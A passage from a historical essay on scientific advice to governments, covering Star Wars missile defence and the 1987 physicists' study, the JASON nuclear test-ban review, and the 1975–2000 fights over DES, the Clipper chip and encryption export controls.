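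They had reasons to want one. Gerold Yonas, later SDI's chief scientist, recalled that Congress was close to rejecting the new MX missile, that a popular movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that Catholic bishops had questioned whether such weapons were moral.

About 50 officials, contractors and scientists came to dinner at the White House on the night of the speech. One of the scientists told the Los Angeles Times that the speech stunned most of his colleagues but that Teller was "just beaming".

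### What Keyworth and Teller contributed

Accounts of the technical advice conflict. Keyworth (2006), in *Policy, Politics and Science in The White House*, says that a classified group of his White House Science Council had already found dramatic changes in defensive technology. Reagan asked him for a go/no-go opinion on whether SDI was feasible, which he calls "the most momentous and terrifying decision ever thrust upon me". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* supports him, reporting at the time that a task force that included Teller had told Reagan early in 1983 that the idea seemed technically feasible.

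Other accounts make the advice sound much weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes the panel's recommendations as "lukewarm", and the Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat* reports that a study by the same council had advised against using high-power lasers for missile defence. Physics Today's *Revisiting the British reaction to Reagan's Star Wars* states that Reagan did not consult Keyworth.

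That last claim is probably too strong. According to SpaceNews, McFarlane showed Keyworth the speech on 19 March, four days before Reagan gave it. Keyworth had time to give an opinion but not to organise a study. Refusing his support might have embarrassed the White House, but by his own account the idea was Reagan's and the president did not need his help with the policy.

After the speech, Keyworth became what he calls a "single-issue Science Advisor". He travelled to allied capitals to tell their leaders that SDI was not negotiable. In June 1985 he assured the White House chief of staff that two new Livermore lasers could permit a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988–89 (Keyworth (1985), in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*).

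Teller had spent years persuading Reagan that missile defence was possible, but he had less success promoting the weapon he favoured, an X-ray laser that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to produce intense beams of X-rays. A month after the speech, White House officials indicated that the programme would be non-nuclear. The government later kept the X-ray laser only as a backup.

Many people who had run such programmes were dismayed. William Perry, who had overseen $1 billion a year of research on defensive weapons under President Carter, told the Los Angeles Times, "Too bad it's a fantasy." Even Yonas said nobody believed in a leakproof defence. The administration gradually changed the aim from replacing nuclear deterrence to strengthening it.

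Technical reviews followed the decision. The Fletcher study, which the government commissioned after the speech, considered several beam weapons and found deficiencies in all of them, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, wrote a critical report for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The computer scientist David Parnas left an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day in June 1985 because he had concluded that nobody could write software of the necessary size and accuracy and trust it to work the first time.

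By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse SDI money, as Gronlund recounts. Many of their colleagues wanted the money, and the SDI office said in 1985 that it had 1,000 proposals from universities.

### The Physical Society's study

In November 1983 the American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, authorised its own study of directed-energy weapons, which fire beams of light or particles instead of rockets. A laser in orbit, or one on the ground with mirrors in orbit, would burn through a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it could release its warheads and decoys.

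Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led a group of 15, including scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Military Academy. Two private foundations paid for the work. The group worked for a year and a half with access to secret information, according to Lubkin (1987) in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. A Pentagon official had encouraged the American Physical Society, hoping its study would help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

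The group's access to classified information gave the government some control over the report. The group submitted what it considered an unclassified report in September 1986, and SDI officials replied in December that about half of it was secret. In March 1987 they sent back a version with cuts that the group rejected, and the two sides negotiated over what to restore. The Society released the report on 23 April.

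*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) compared what each technology had achieved with what a defence of the whole country would need. The table lists the main gaps and uses the group's corrected figure for the chemical laser.

| Technology | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (continuous infrared beam) | 1 megawatt | 20 megawatts | 20 times |
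| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | 10 kilojoules a pulse | 100 megajoules a pulse | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser (light from a fast electron beam) | 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Mirrors that correct for the atmosphere | Fewer than 100 moving elements | More than 10,000 | More than 100 times |

The free-electron laser was one of the two that Keyworth had called breakthroughs. The chemical laser was much closer to its target, but the group doubted that engineers could enlarge the best-performing model.

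Clouds would block lasers on the ground, so the group estimated that a system would need five widely separated sites to have at least one clear 99.7% of the time. (This assumes cloud over each site about 31% of the time, since 0.31⁵ is about 0.003.) Battle stations in orbit would each need 100 to 700 kilowatts just to stay in working order, which meant perhaps a hundred or more nuclear reactors in space. The Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even if the defence destroyed 80% of the missiles in the boost phase, its later layers would still have to sort 100,000 objects.

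The group concluded that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work. It said there was too little information to decide either way, though Gronlund summarises its conclusion as a finding that SDI was unworkable. The group did not study interceptor rockets, which the SDI office was by then emphasising for early deployment.

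SDI officials said the report was out of date when it was published. They claimed improvements of "several orders of magnitude" in free-electron lasers and particle beams in the seven months since the group had finished its work (American Institute of Physics, 1987). Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, found an error in the summary, which said chemical lasers needed at least a hundredfold improvement even though the body of the report gave a measured power above one megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel admitted the mistake and blamed it on a change in the secrecy rules during the review. The error did not affect the much larger gaps for the other lasers.

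### How many satellites

The same critics argued over how many laser satellites a defence would need. A satellite can fire only at missiles within range, and most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Adding satellites also shortens the average distance to each target, which makes the laser more intense there because the beam spreads and its intensity falls with the square of the distance.

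In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan started from the area that each satellite has to cover. With *N* satellites in orbit, the one above the launch sites is responsible for a circle of radius

*R* = 2*R*ₑ / √(*zN*)

where *R*ₑ is the radius of the Earth, about 6,370 kilometres, and *z* is a factor of about 3 that reflects orbits chosen to concentrate satellites over the Soviet launch sites. For 100 satellites, *R* is about 740 kilometres. The average horizontal distance to a target within the circle is less, about 520 kilometres. If the satellite is 500 kilometres up, the average range is √(520² + 500²), or about 720 kilometres.

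The study group had used 2,000 kilometres, the figure it heard most often in briefings. A laser at that distance would have to be nearly eight times as bright to do the same damage. Canavan's method also shows how the result depends on altitude:

| Satellites | Average range from 500 km up | Average range from 1,000 km up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,150 km | 1,440 km |
| 100 | 720 km | 1,130 km |
| 400 | 560 km | 1,030 km |

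Canavan wanted many weak lasers in low orbits. He estimated that the number of satellites needed was inversely proportional to the square root of the lasers' brightness. Lasers a quarter as bright would then require twice as many satellites, but the whole fleet would weigh half as much if each satellite's mass were proportional to its laser's brightness.

Bloembergen and Patel accepted that shorter ranges reduced the power required. They objected that low satellites were easy to attack, and that most of the designs they had seen put the satellites about 1,000 kilometres up. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the satellites would survive than about geometry. The study group had a strong argument on survival, because satellites follow known orbits and carry delicate mirrors and sensors. A laser too weak to destroy missiles could still destroy the defensive satellites.

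### The Soviet argument for cheap countermeasures

Soviet scientists made a similar case to their own government. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led a committee of scientists that studied space weapons soon after Reagan's speech. The committee argued that the Soviet Union did not need an SDI of its own because it could use decoys, shield its missiles, build more of them or attack the satellites, all at much lower cost than the American defence.

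Americans disagreed about how many warheads a shielded missile could carry. Canavan calculated that a missile with a uniform heat-resistant coating could carry only 30 to 50% of its usual warheads. Bloembergen and Patel assumed a coating half as thick and got 60 to 70%.

Velikhov became an arms control adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev nevertheless would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if SDI was limited, and Reagan refused to limit it. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would never be effective and should not hold up arms cuts. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

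The timing suggests the scientists helped. Their argument gave Gorbachev a way to drop his condition without appearing to leave his country undefended. But he had heard much of it before Reykjavik and still insisted on limits there, so the argument was not enough by itself. He also wanted to reduce military spending, and political advisers were urging him to separate the two issues. His government kept missile defence tied to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989.

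Keyworth credits Reagan's refusal to trade away SDI at Reykjavik with beginning the fall of the Berlin Wall. The refusal may have shown Gorbachev that he could not bargain the programme away, but that does not mean he feared it would work. Gronlund attributes Clinton's cancellation of SDI in 1993 to expert opposition, though the collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the threat SDI was meant to counter.

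### The 2025 study and Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptor rockets in orbit. Within weeks the American Physical Society published a new study of defences against long-range missiles, which it had begun well before the order. The physicists considered a few missiles from North Korea, a much smaller threat than the one Reagan had considered.

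They estimated that a defence would need more than a thousand orbiting interceptors to counter one modern solid-fuelled missile, and about 16,000 to counter a salvo of ten. The numbers are large for the same reason as in Canavan's formula. The missile's engines burn for only about three minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby, and nearly all the others will be too far away.

The study did not review Golden Dome's design, but Trump's order also covered Russia and China, which have far more missiles than North Korea. Supporters of the programme reply that rockets now launch thousands of satellites at a fraction of the old cost. That answers the objection that each interceptor costs too much, but an enemy can still force the defence to grow by adding missiles. In May 2025 Trump announced that the system would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years.

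### Small tests and ageing weapons

The treaty of 1963 had left underground tests legal, and before 1995 the main obstacle to banning them was verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them to 150 kilotons, but argued for years about how to measure an explosion's yield. A few American and Soviet physicists, including Velikhov and Frank von Hippel, proposed that teams from both countries measure the same tests with both sides' methods. The experiment, in 1988, showed that seismic measurements worked. Both countries ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990.

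Talks on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear tests, began in 1994, but negotiators soon disagreed about which explosions counted as tests. According to the American energy and nuclear policy institute IEER (2012), the United States wanted to permit explosions equal to four pounds of chemical explosive, Russia a few tens of tons and France several hundred tons. China also wanted several hundred tons if the treaty allowed any exceptions.

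Some American officials argued that the country needed tests with yields of several hundred tons to keep its weapons reliable. In a Teller–Ulam weapon, a fission bomb called the primary sets off a more powerful part called the secondary. A little hydrogen gas inside the primary fuses during the explosion and greatly increases, or boosts, the primary's power. If age or a replacement part weakened the primary too much, the secondary might fail.

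The Energy Department asked JASON to study the question. Garwin (1995) explains in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* that the group then had about 50 members, who did most of their work in six or seven weeks each summer. The physicist Sidney Drell, who had publicly contradicted the Pentagon over Safeguard, chaired the study. Its 14 authors included Garwin and four men who had spent their careers at the weapons laboratories. Two had designed primaries, one secondaries, and one had been in charge of most of the other parts of a warhead.

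The scientists advising on the zero-yield test ban in 1995 examined each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. They reviewed how engineers had certified it, how it was ageing, and its performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield expected from the primary and the lowest yield needed. They could draw on more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them involving modern weapons. They also reviewed past faults that designers had needed nuclear tests to find or fix, and traced most of these to incomplete design work rather than age.

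Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, then considered what tests of different sizes would add:

| Size of test | What it could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Useful, but only if tests continue indefinitely |
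| Over 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works | Necessary only if such a fault appears |

JASON's most important judgement was about 500-ton tests. A few years of such tests would improve scientists' understanding, but could not show whether parts made 20 years later would work. The United States would also have to test the remade weapons to find out, and the agreement would then no longer be a complete ban. JASON thought that inspecting warheads, replacing old parts and increasing the warheads' margins, for example by changing the gas more often, would do more for reliability. It concluded that the United States could sign a permanent ban, provided it could withdraw if a serious fault appeared.

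### Clinton's choice

The authors agreed on their summary by 16 July 1995, and Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories. On 4 August a senator read part of it aloud, out of context, to support spending $50 million on the smallest kind of test. The Energy Department released the whole summary that day. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek "a true zero yield comprehensive test ban".

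JASON's advice came before the decision and matched it closely, and Gronlund credits it with a large effect. But Clinton already wanted a ban and other governments were pressing for one, so he would probably have pursued a treaty anyway. The advice is more likely to have affected the treaty's yield limit. Clinton's own government had been asking to keep four-pound tests, and the study removed the best technical reason for them. A limit of zero was also easier to defend in negotiations, because any other limit would have reopened the argument about whose preferred tests to allow.

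JASON was not entirely independent. After JASON's 1994 review of the Energy Department's plans for maintaining weapons without tests, Mello (1995) complained in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* that many members, including Drell, had close ties to the department, and that the department had not asked which of its projects were essential. The criticism has merit, because a group that works for a department usually answers the questions the department chooses. But those ties also made the 1995 finding more persuasive, because officials could not easily dismiss four veteran weapons experts as uninformed.

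### The price of agreement and the Senate vote

JASON had supported a ban on condition that the government steadily fund a programme to study, maintain and rebuild the weapons, and Clinton accepted. The stockpile stewardship programme, which used powerful computers and lasers, soon cost about $4.5 billion a year, much of it spent at the laboratories that were giving up testing. In his announcement Clinton said that the directors of the three laboratories had assured him the programme could maintain the deterrent without tests. He also promised to consult them every year and to consider withdrawing from the treaty if they lost confidence in a vital weapon. Kennedy had made a similar bargain with the Joint Chiefs in 1963.

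Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate did not take it up until October 1999, when its Republican leaders scheduled a vote at short notice. Six days before the vote, the laboratory directors testified that the weapons were safe and reliable, but that they could not guarantee the stewardship programme would always be able to replace testing. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, had the strongest reservations about a permanent ban at zero yield.

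This testimony was close to the position of JASON, which had also warned that accumulated changes in the weapons might eventually reduce confidence in them, but opponents quoted it as proof that the treaty was unsafe. The testimony differed from JASON's advice mainly because senators in 1999 asked whether there was any risk, whereas the White House in 1995 had asked whether the risk was acceptable.

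The Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 19 more votes for a two-thirds majority. Only four Republicans supported it. If the directors had been more confident, the opponents would have lost a good argument, but the treaty's supporters would probably not have won over 19 more senators in a few days. The United States kept to the ban without ratifying the treaty.

### The call to resume testing

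At the end of October 2025 Trump said he had told the Department of War, his new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the order went to the wrong department, because the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

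Experts interviewed for Losey (2025, *Experts*) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The United States has data from more than 1,000 tests and China from about 45, so China would probably learn more from each new test. Killian, Rabi and Bethe made much the same argument to Eisenhower in 1958.

The government has also been working on ways to detect other countries' nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China is secretly conducting such tests. Decoupling is the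 muffling effect that Albert Latter described in 1959.

Inspections are also under discussion again. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

Even an American safety board has had trouble getting information about the Nevada site. Its chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that officials had denied the board unredacted reports, operational databases and the schedules of highly hazardous activities, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

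## Cryptographers, the Clipper chip and export controls, 1975–2000

The cryptographers who fought American encryption policy from 1975 to 2000 mostly worked for universities and companies. They had no official position to lose, unlike most of the physicists who advised on missiles and test bans, who worked inside the government and could have their access cut off. In the 1970s the cryptographers argued that a new government encryption standard was too weak. In the 1990s they opposed export controls on strong encryption and a plan to give the authorities copies of the keys to encrypted telephone calls. By early 2000 the government had given way on nearly all of this. The cryptographers' influence on that outcome is harder to judge, because the software industry wanted the same result and had far more money at stake.

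### Keys and key length

Encryption uses a set of rules, called a cipher, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the cipher has no weakness, the best an eavesdropper can do is try one key after another, which is called a brute-force attack.

Engineers measure a key's length in bits, or binary digits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the time needed to search them all, and ten added bits make the search 1,024 times as long.

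With a traditional cipher, both people need the same key before they start. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published public-key cryptography, which avoids this. Each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. Strangers could now communicate securely, and governments began to lose their near-monopoly on good encryption.

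### The 56-bit standard

In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards began looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM offered one, and the bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, to evaluate it. In 1977, the bureau adopted the cipher, which had a 56-bit key, as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The NSA's own declassified history of the period shows that the agency was divided. It had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone traffic on a large scale, which was a reason to give the country a good cipher. But a good cipher might also spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. The agency therefore helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force, but also tried to persuade the company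 to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

Diffie and Hellman thought the 56-bit key much too short. In August 1976 Diffie took their design for a key-finding machine to a government workshop, described in Meissner's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). The machine would have a million chips, each testing a key every microsecond, or 10¹² keys a second. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys would take about 20 hours, and on average the machine would find the right one in half that time. Diffie and Hellman put the cost at $20 million, or about $5,000 a key if the machine ran for four or five years. Cheaper computing might reduce the cost per key to $50 within ten years. They worried more about the NSA, which had the means to build such a machine, than about criminals.

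They asked for a key of 128 to 256 bits. The table shows how much longer a machine as fast as theirs would have taken to break a key of that length.

| Key length | Where it came up | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual export limit in the mid-1990s | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 second |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
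| 64 bits | The length the NSA wanted to reduce | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | Diffie and Hellman's minimum | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10 billion billion years |

The industry engineers at the workshop thought each chip would cost $50, not $10, and that the machine would cost $72 million, could not be ready before 1990 and had a 10 to 20% chance of working. Several also said that a 56-bit cipher was about the most a single chip could hold, and that a more complex one might have to wait two years. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. An engineer from Bell Laboratories gave him some support, calculating that a million-dollar machine would need nine years for the job in 1976 but only about a month by the mid-1980s.

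The National Bureau of Standards kept the key at 56 bits. It said participants at a second workshop generally thought that length was adequate for money transfers and other economic data. The bureau promised to review the standard every five years.

Critics suspected that the NSA had also built in a secret weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) rejected that charge but confirmed that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

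As far as anyone outside the secret agencies knows, they were right. But the standard stayed in use much longer than ten years. When the NSA proposed a stronger cipher in 1987, banks had already spent so much on DES that they asked to keep it, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used cipher in the world. Some participants in the second workshop had claimed that the cost of a search would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, an attacker could search a key about 3.3 bits longer every five years for the same money, so eight extra bits would have extended the life of the standard by about 12 years, and 72 extra bits by over a century. Diffie and Hellman may have been too pessimistic about how soon someone would build the machine, but a longer key would have helped protect users who were slow to change.

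### The right to publish

The National Security Agency worried about what cryptographers were publishing. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a forthcoming conference might break arms export rules. The letter alarmed researchers, some of whom wondered whether the government might arrest them. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

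Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, first sought a law that would let a government board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. When that failed, he began talks with academics, and they agreed on a panel to review papers that authors chose to submit. Hellman, who had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest in some of this work, voted for it. The panel asked for few changes. The NSA had to rely on persuasion because most of these researchers had no security clearance that the government could withdraw, as it had withdrawn Oppenheimer's.

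### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s even the NSA thought DES was near the end of its useful life. The government wanted stronger encryption that would still let the police read messages with a court's permission. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using an 80-bit key and a secret cipher (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993).

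Each chip would have its own built-in key, and the government would hold a copy in two parts, an arrangement called key escrow. The administration later chose a branch of the Treasury to hold one part and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, to hold the other. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts.

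The chip's designers split the key into two parts, each useless without the other. Suppose the key is 1011. One agency holds 0110, chosen at random, and the other holds 1101. To recover the key, investigators compare the two parts digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1011. Someone with only the first part learns nothing, because the key could still be any four binary digits, depending on the second part. A corrupt official would therefore need an accomplice in the other agency.

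The government had serious reasons for wanting Clipper. Wiretaps were an established way to investigate drug gangs and terrorists, and a classified FBI report of 1992 had warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Clipper would give the police no new powers, since they would still need legal authorisation for each wiretap, and it would give ordinary callers much better protection than they had.

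An obvious objection was that criminals would not buy a telephone to which the government held the keys. The NSA did not expect them to, according to *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 1994). It wanted only to avoid circulating a strong product that they could easily use against the government. Officials could not stop a determined criminal from finding other encryption, but they could try to keep encryption that the government could not read from becoming standard in ordinary telephones.

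The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, complained that the administration had made its decision before consulting the public. Because the cipher was secret, most cryptographers could not check it and had to rely on a few experts whom the government invited to examine it. Few buyers outside the government bought the chip.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the safeguard meant to keep them within the escrow scheme. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that his finding did not help anyone eavesdrop, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps could more simply use another device. The reply was fair, but it in effect admitted that a voluntary scheme would not stop people from avoiding escrow if they wanted to.

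*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the discovery as the final blow to the Clipper chip, but the administration did not abandon key escrow. That July, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who wanted looser export controls, that the administration was open to systems that ran in software and used private companies to hold the keys. By 1996 officials were calling this "key recovery" and promoting it as a service for customers who might lose their own keys.

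### Export controls

The American government relied on export controls to limit encryption, since no law restricted it inside the country. It classed encryption products as munitions, and in the mid-1990s most products with keys longer than 40 bits needed an export licence from the State Department, which the NSA advised. A 40-bit key has 65,536 times fewer possible values than a 56-bit one and by then gave almost no protection. Making two versions of a program was expensive, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone, including Americans.

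Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, as intended, but other countries were producing it too. In June 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES.

In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The licences lasted six months and depended on the companies' progress. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than 50 eventually joined. Many of them may never have intended to develop key recovery. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA belonged to the alliance, wrote in The New York Times a year later that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

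### The reports of 1996 and 1997

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to study cryptography policy. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the council's committee recommended that the government promote the wide use of encryption and progressively relax export controls, but not abolish them. It also thought that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States.

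Thirteen of the committee's 16 members held security clearances. After secret briefings, they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. Ellsberg had described officials dismissing outsiders who did not know the secrets, but officials could not easily do that to these members.

The next year eleven specialists, including Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key cipher, examined what key recovery would require. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) pointed out that the police and ordinary users needed different things, without arguing about whether the police should have access. A business might want a spare key to its stored files but had little reason to keep one for a finished telephone call. The police wanted to decrypt calls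 and messages quickly and without the user's knowledge.

A system that allowed this would give thieves and dishonest employees a new way in, and any large store of keys would be an attractive target. It would also have to work across thousands of products and many countries' police forces. The group thought that building such a system securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". The system would make encryption more expensive, so fewer people would use encryption.

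Abelson and colleagues left it to supporters of key recovery to show that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This cautious conclusion did not settle the policy, because a minister could accept every technical point and still decide that catching more criminals justified some loss of security.

### The machine of 1998

Researchers had been improving on Diffie and Hellman's design for years. In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), the Canadian cryptographer Michael Wiener described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in an average of 3.5 hours. The NSA disputed such estimates, suggesting that the special chips would cost about $1,000 each, although a commercial manufacturer had quoted about $10. Officials continued to talk as if breaking DES would take thousands of computers.

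The Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine to settle whether the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was secure. It cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it needed about nine days to try every key, and on average half that time to find the right one. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

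In a foreword to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's book about its DES-cracking machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES anyway because they had invested so much in it. In October 2000, the government chose a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, after an open competition won by two Belgian cryptographers. Its keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long, the range that Diffie and Hellman had asked for 24 years earlier.

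### The courts and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, thought the export rules were silly because they restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file so that people can detect changes to it. He wrote a small program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. After years of failing to get permission to publish it, he sued the State Department in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support.

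Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the text programmers write, is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the export licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. That November, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Patel also struck down the new rules in 1997, but the government kept them in force while it appealed.

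Phil Karn, an engineer, was less successful in a similar case. He wanted to export a disk containing the source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad, but the State Department classed the disk as a defence article. A judge in Washington dismissed his lawsuit in March 1996, calling the matter a political question.

The government then loosened the controls in stages. In September 1998, two months after the DES machine won its contest, it agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld Patel's ruling. By that summer more than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to end most of the controls. In September the White House announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.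 The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, also let people put encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. This removed most of Bernstein's complaint before a larger panel of judges could rule on it.

### Who defeated key escrow

Cryptographers could fairly claim to have been right about DES and to have got most of what they wanted on escrow and exports. The best evidence on whether they caused the change comes from *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for which Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people involved in the key-escrow policy and interviewed 11. The administration had dropped the policy by around the end of 1997, and most of the 11 gave industry the largest share of the credit.

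Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Microsoft and its allies argued that foreigners would buy German or Israeli products rather than ones the American government could read. That argument became much stronger in 1997, when the OECD, the organisation of wealthy democracies, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. Without other governments' support, an international escrow system was impossible, and American companies would have been almost alone in selling products with escrowed keys.

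The cryptographers' own software and criticisms had less influence on officials. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP worried the government enough that customs agents investigated its export for three years. But McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions, because most people found it too hard to use. Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical objections had at most a minor effect.

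Eleven people's memories of events more than 20 years earlier are limited evidence, especially as several had lobbied on one side or the other. They also disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought industry had little influence and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy, while McConnell said the briefings he helped to send to senior officials never mentioned the court cases. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, thought the National Research Council's study had been very influential because people in Washington saw it as independent. Jim Dempsey, whose organisation had coordinated the eleven specialists' paper, said the paper had stopped the government from simply asking people to trust it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, doubted that campaigners and academics could have won alone, but thought they were formidable in alliance with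 Silicon Valley.

Baker also noticed that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's central claim. Companies might have sold escrowed products abroad if each country had held its own keys, but nobody tested the idea, and nobody would have believed the NSA about markets. Officials deferred much more readily to software companies on what customers would buy than to cryptographers on what was secure.

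The cryptographers influenced policy more by inventing and publishing ciphers than by advising on them. Even if the eleven specialists had praised key recovery instead of criticising it, foreign customers would still have had good reason to avoid American products, and the policy would probably have failed. Without the cryptographers' published research, however, American companies would have faced far fewer competing foreign products, and RSA would have had no public-key cipher to sell.

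Jarvis and Martin explained the end of key escrow, not the end of export controls two years later. The courts more plausibly influenced the later decision, because by then the government had lost an appeal and risked a broader defeat. But Congress was also close to acting, and industry had been lobbying it for years.

The law-enforcement side lost the argument partly because the problem it warned of was still mostly in the future. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, recalled that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Baker maintains that the NSA was right to expect trouble, and that criminals and terrorists now use encryption the authorities cannot break. This is a real drawback of the policy the cryptographers wanted, and it harms victims who had no part in the debate. But strong encryption also protects banking,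 shopping and medical records every day, a benefit that was hard to weigh in 1993 because hardly any of those records were online.

Rotenberg described key escrow as a battle that "doesn't necessarily stay won". The police renewed their demands for access after 2014. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a long, secret NSA effort to break commonly used encryption, partly by inserting weaknesses into commercial products, which suggests that the agency had sought access without waiting for permission. The New York Times reported that the NSA had engineered a flaw in one published standard and then promoted the standard internationally.

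## Police access to encrypted messages, 2014–2026

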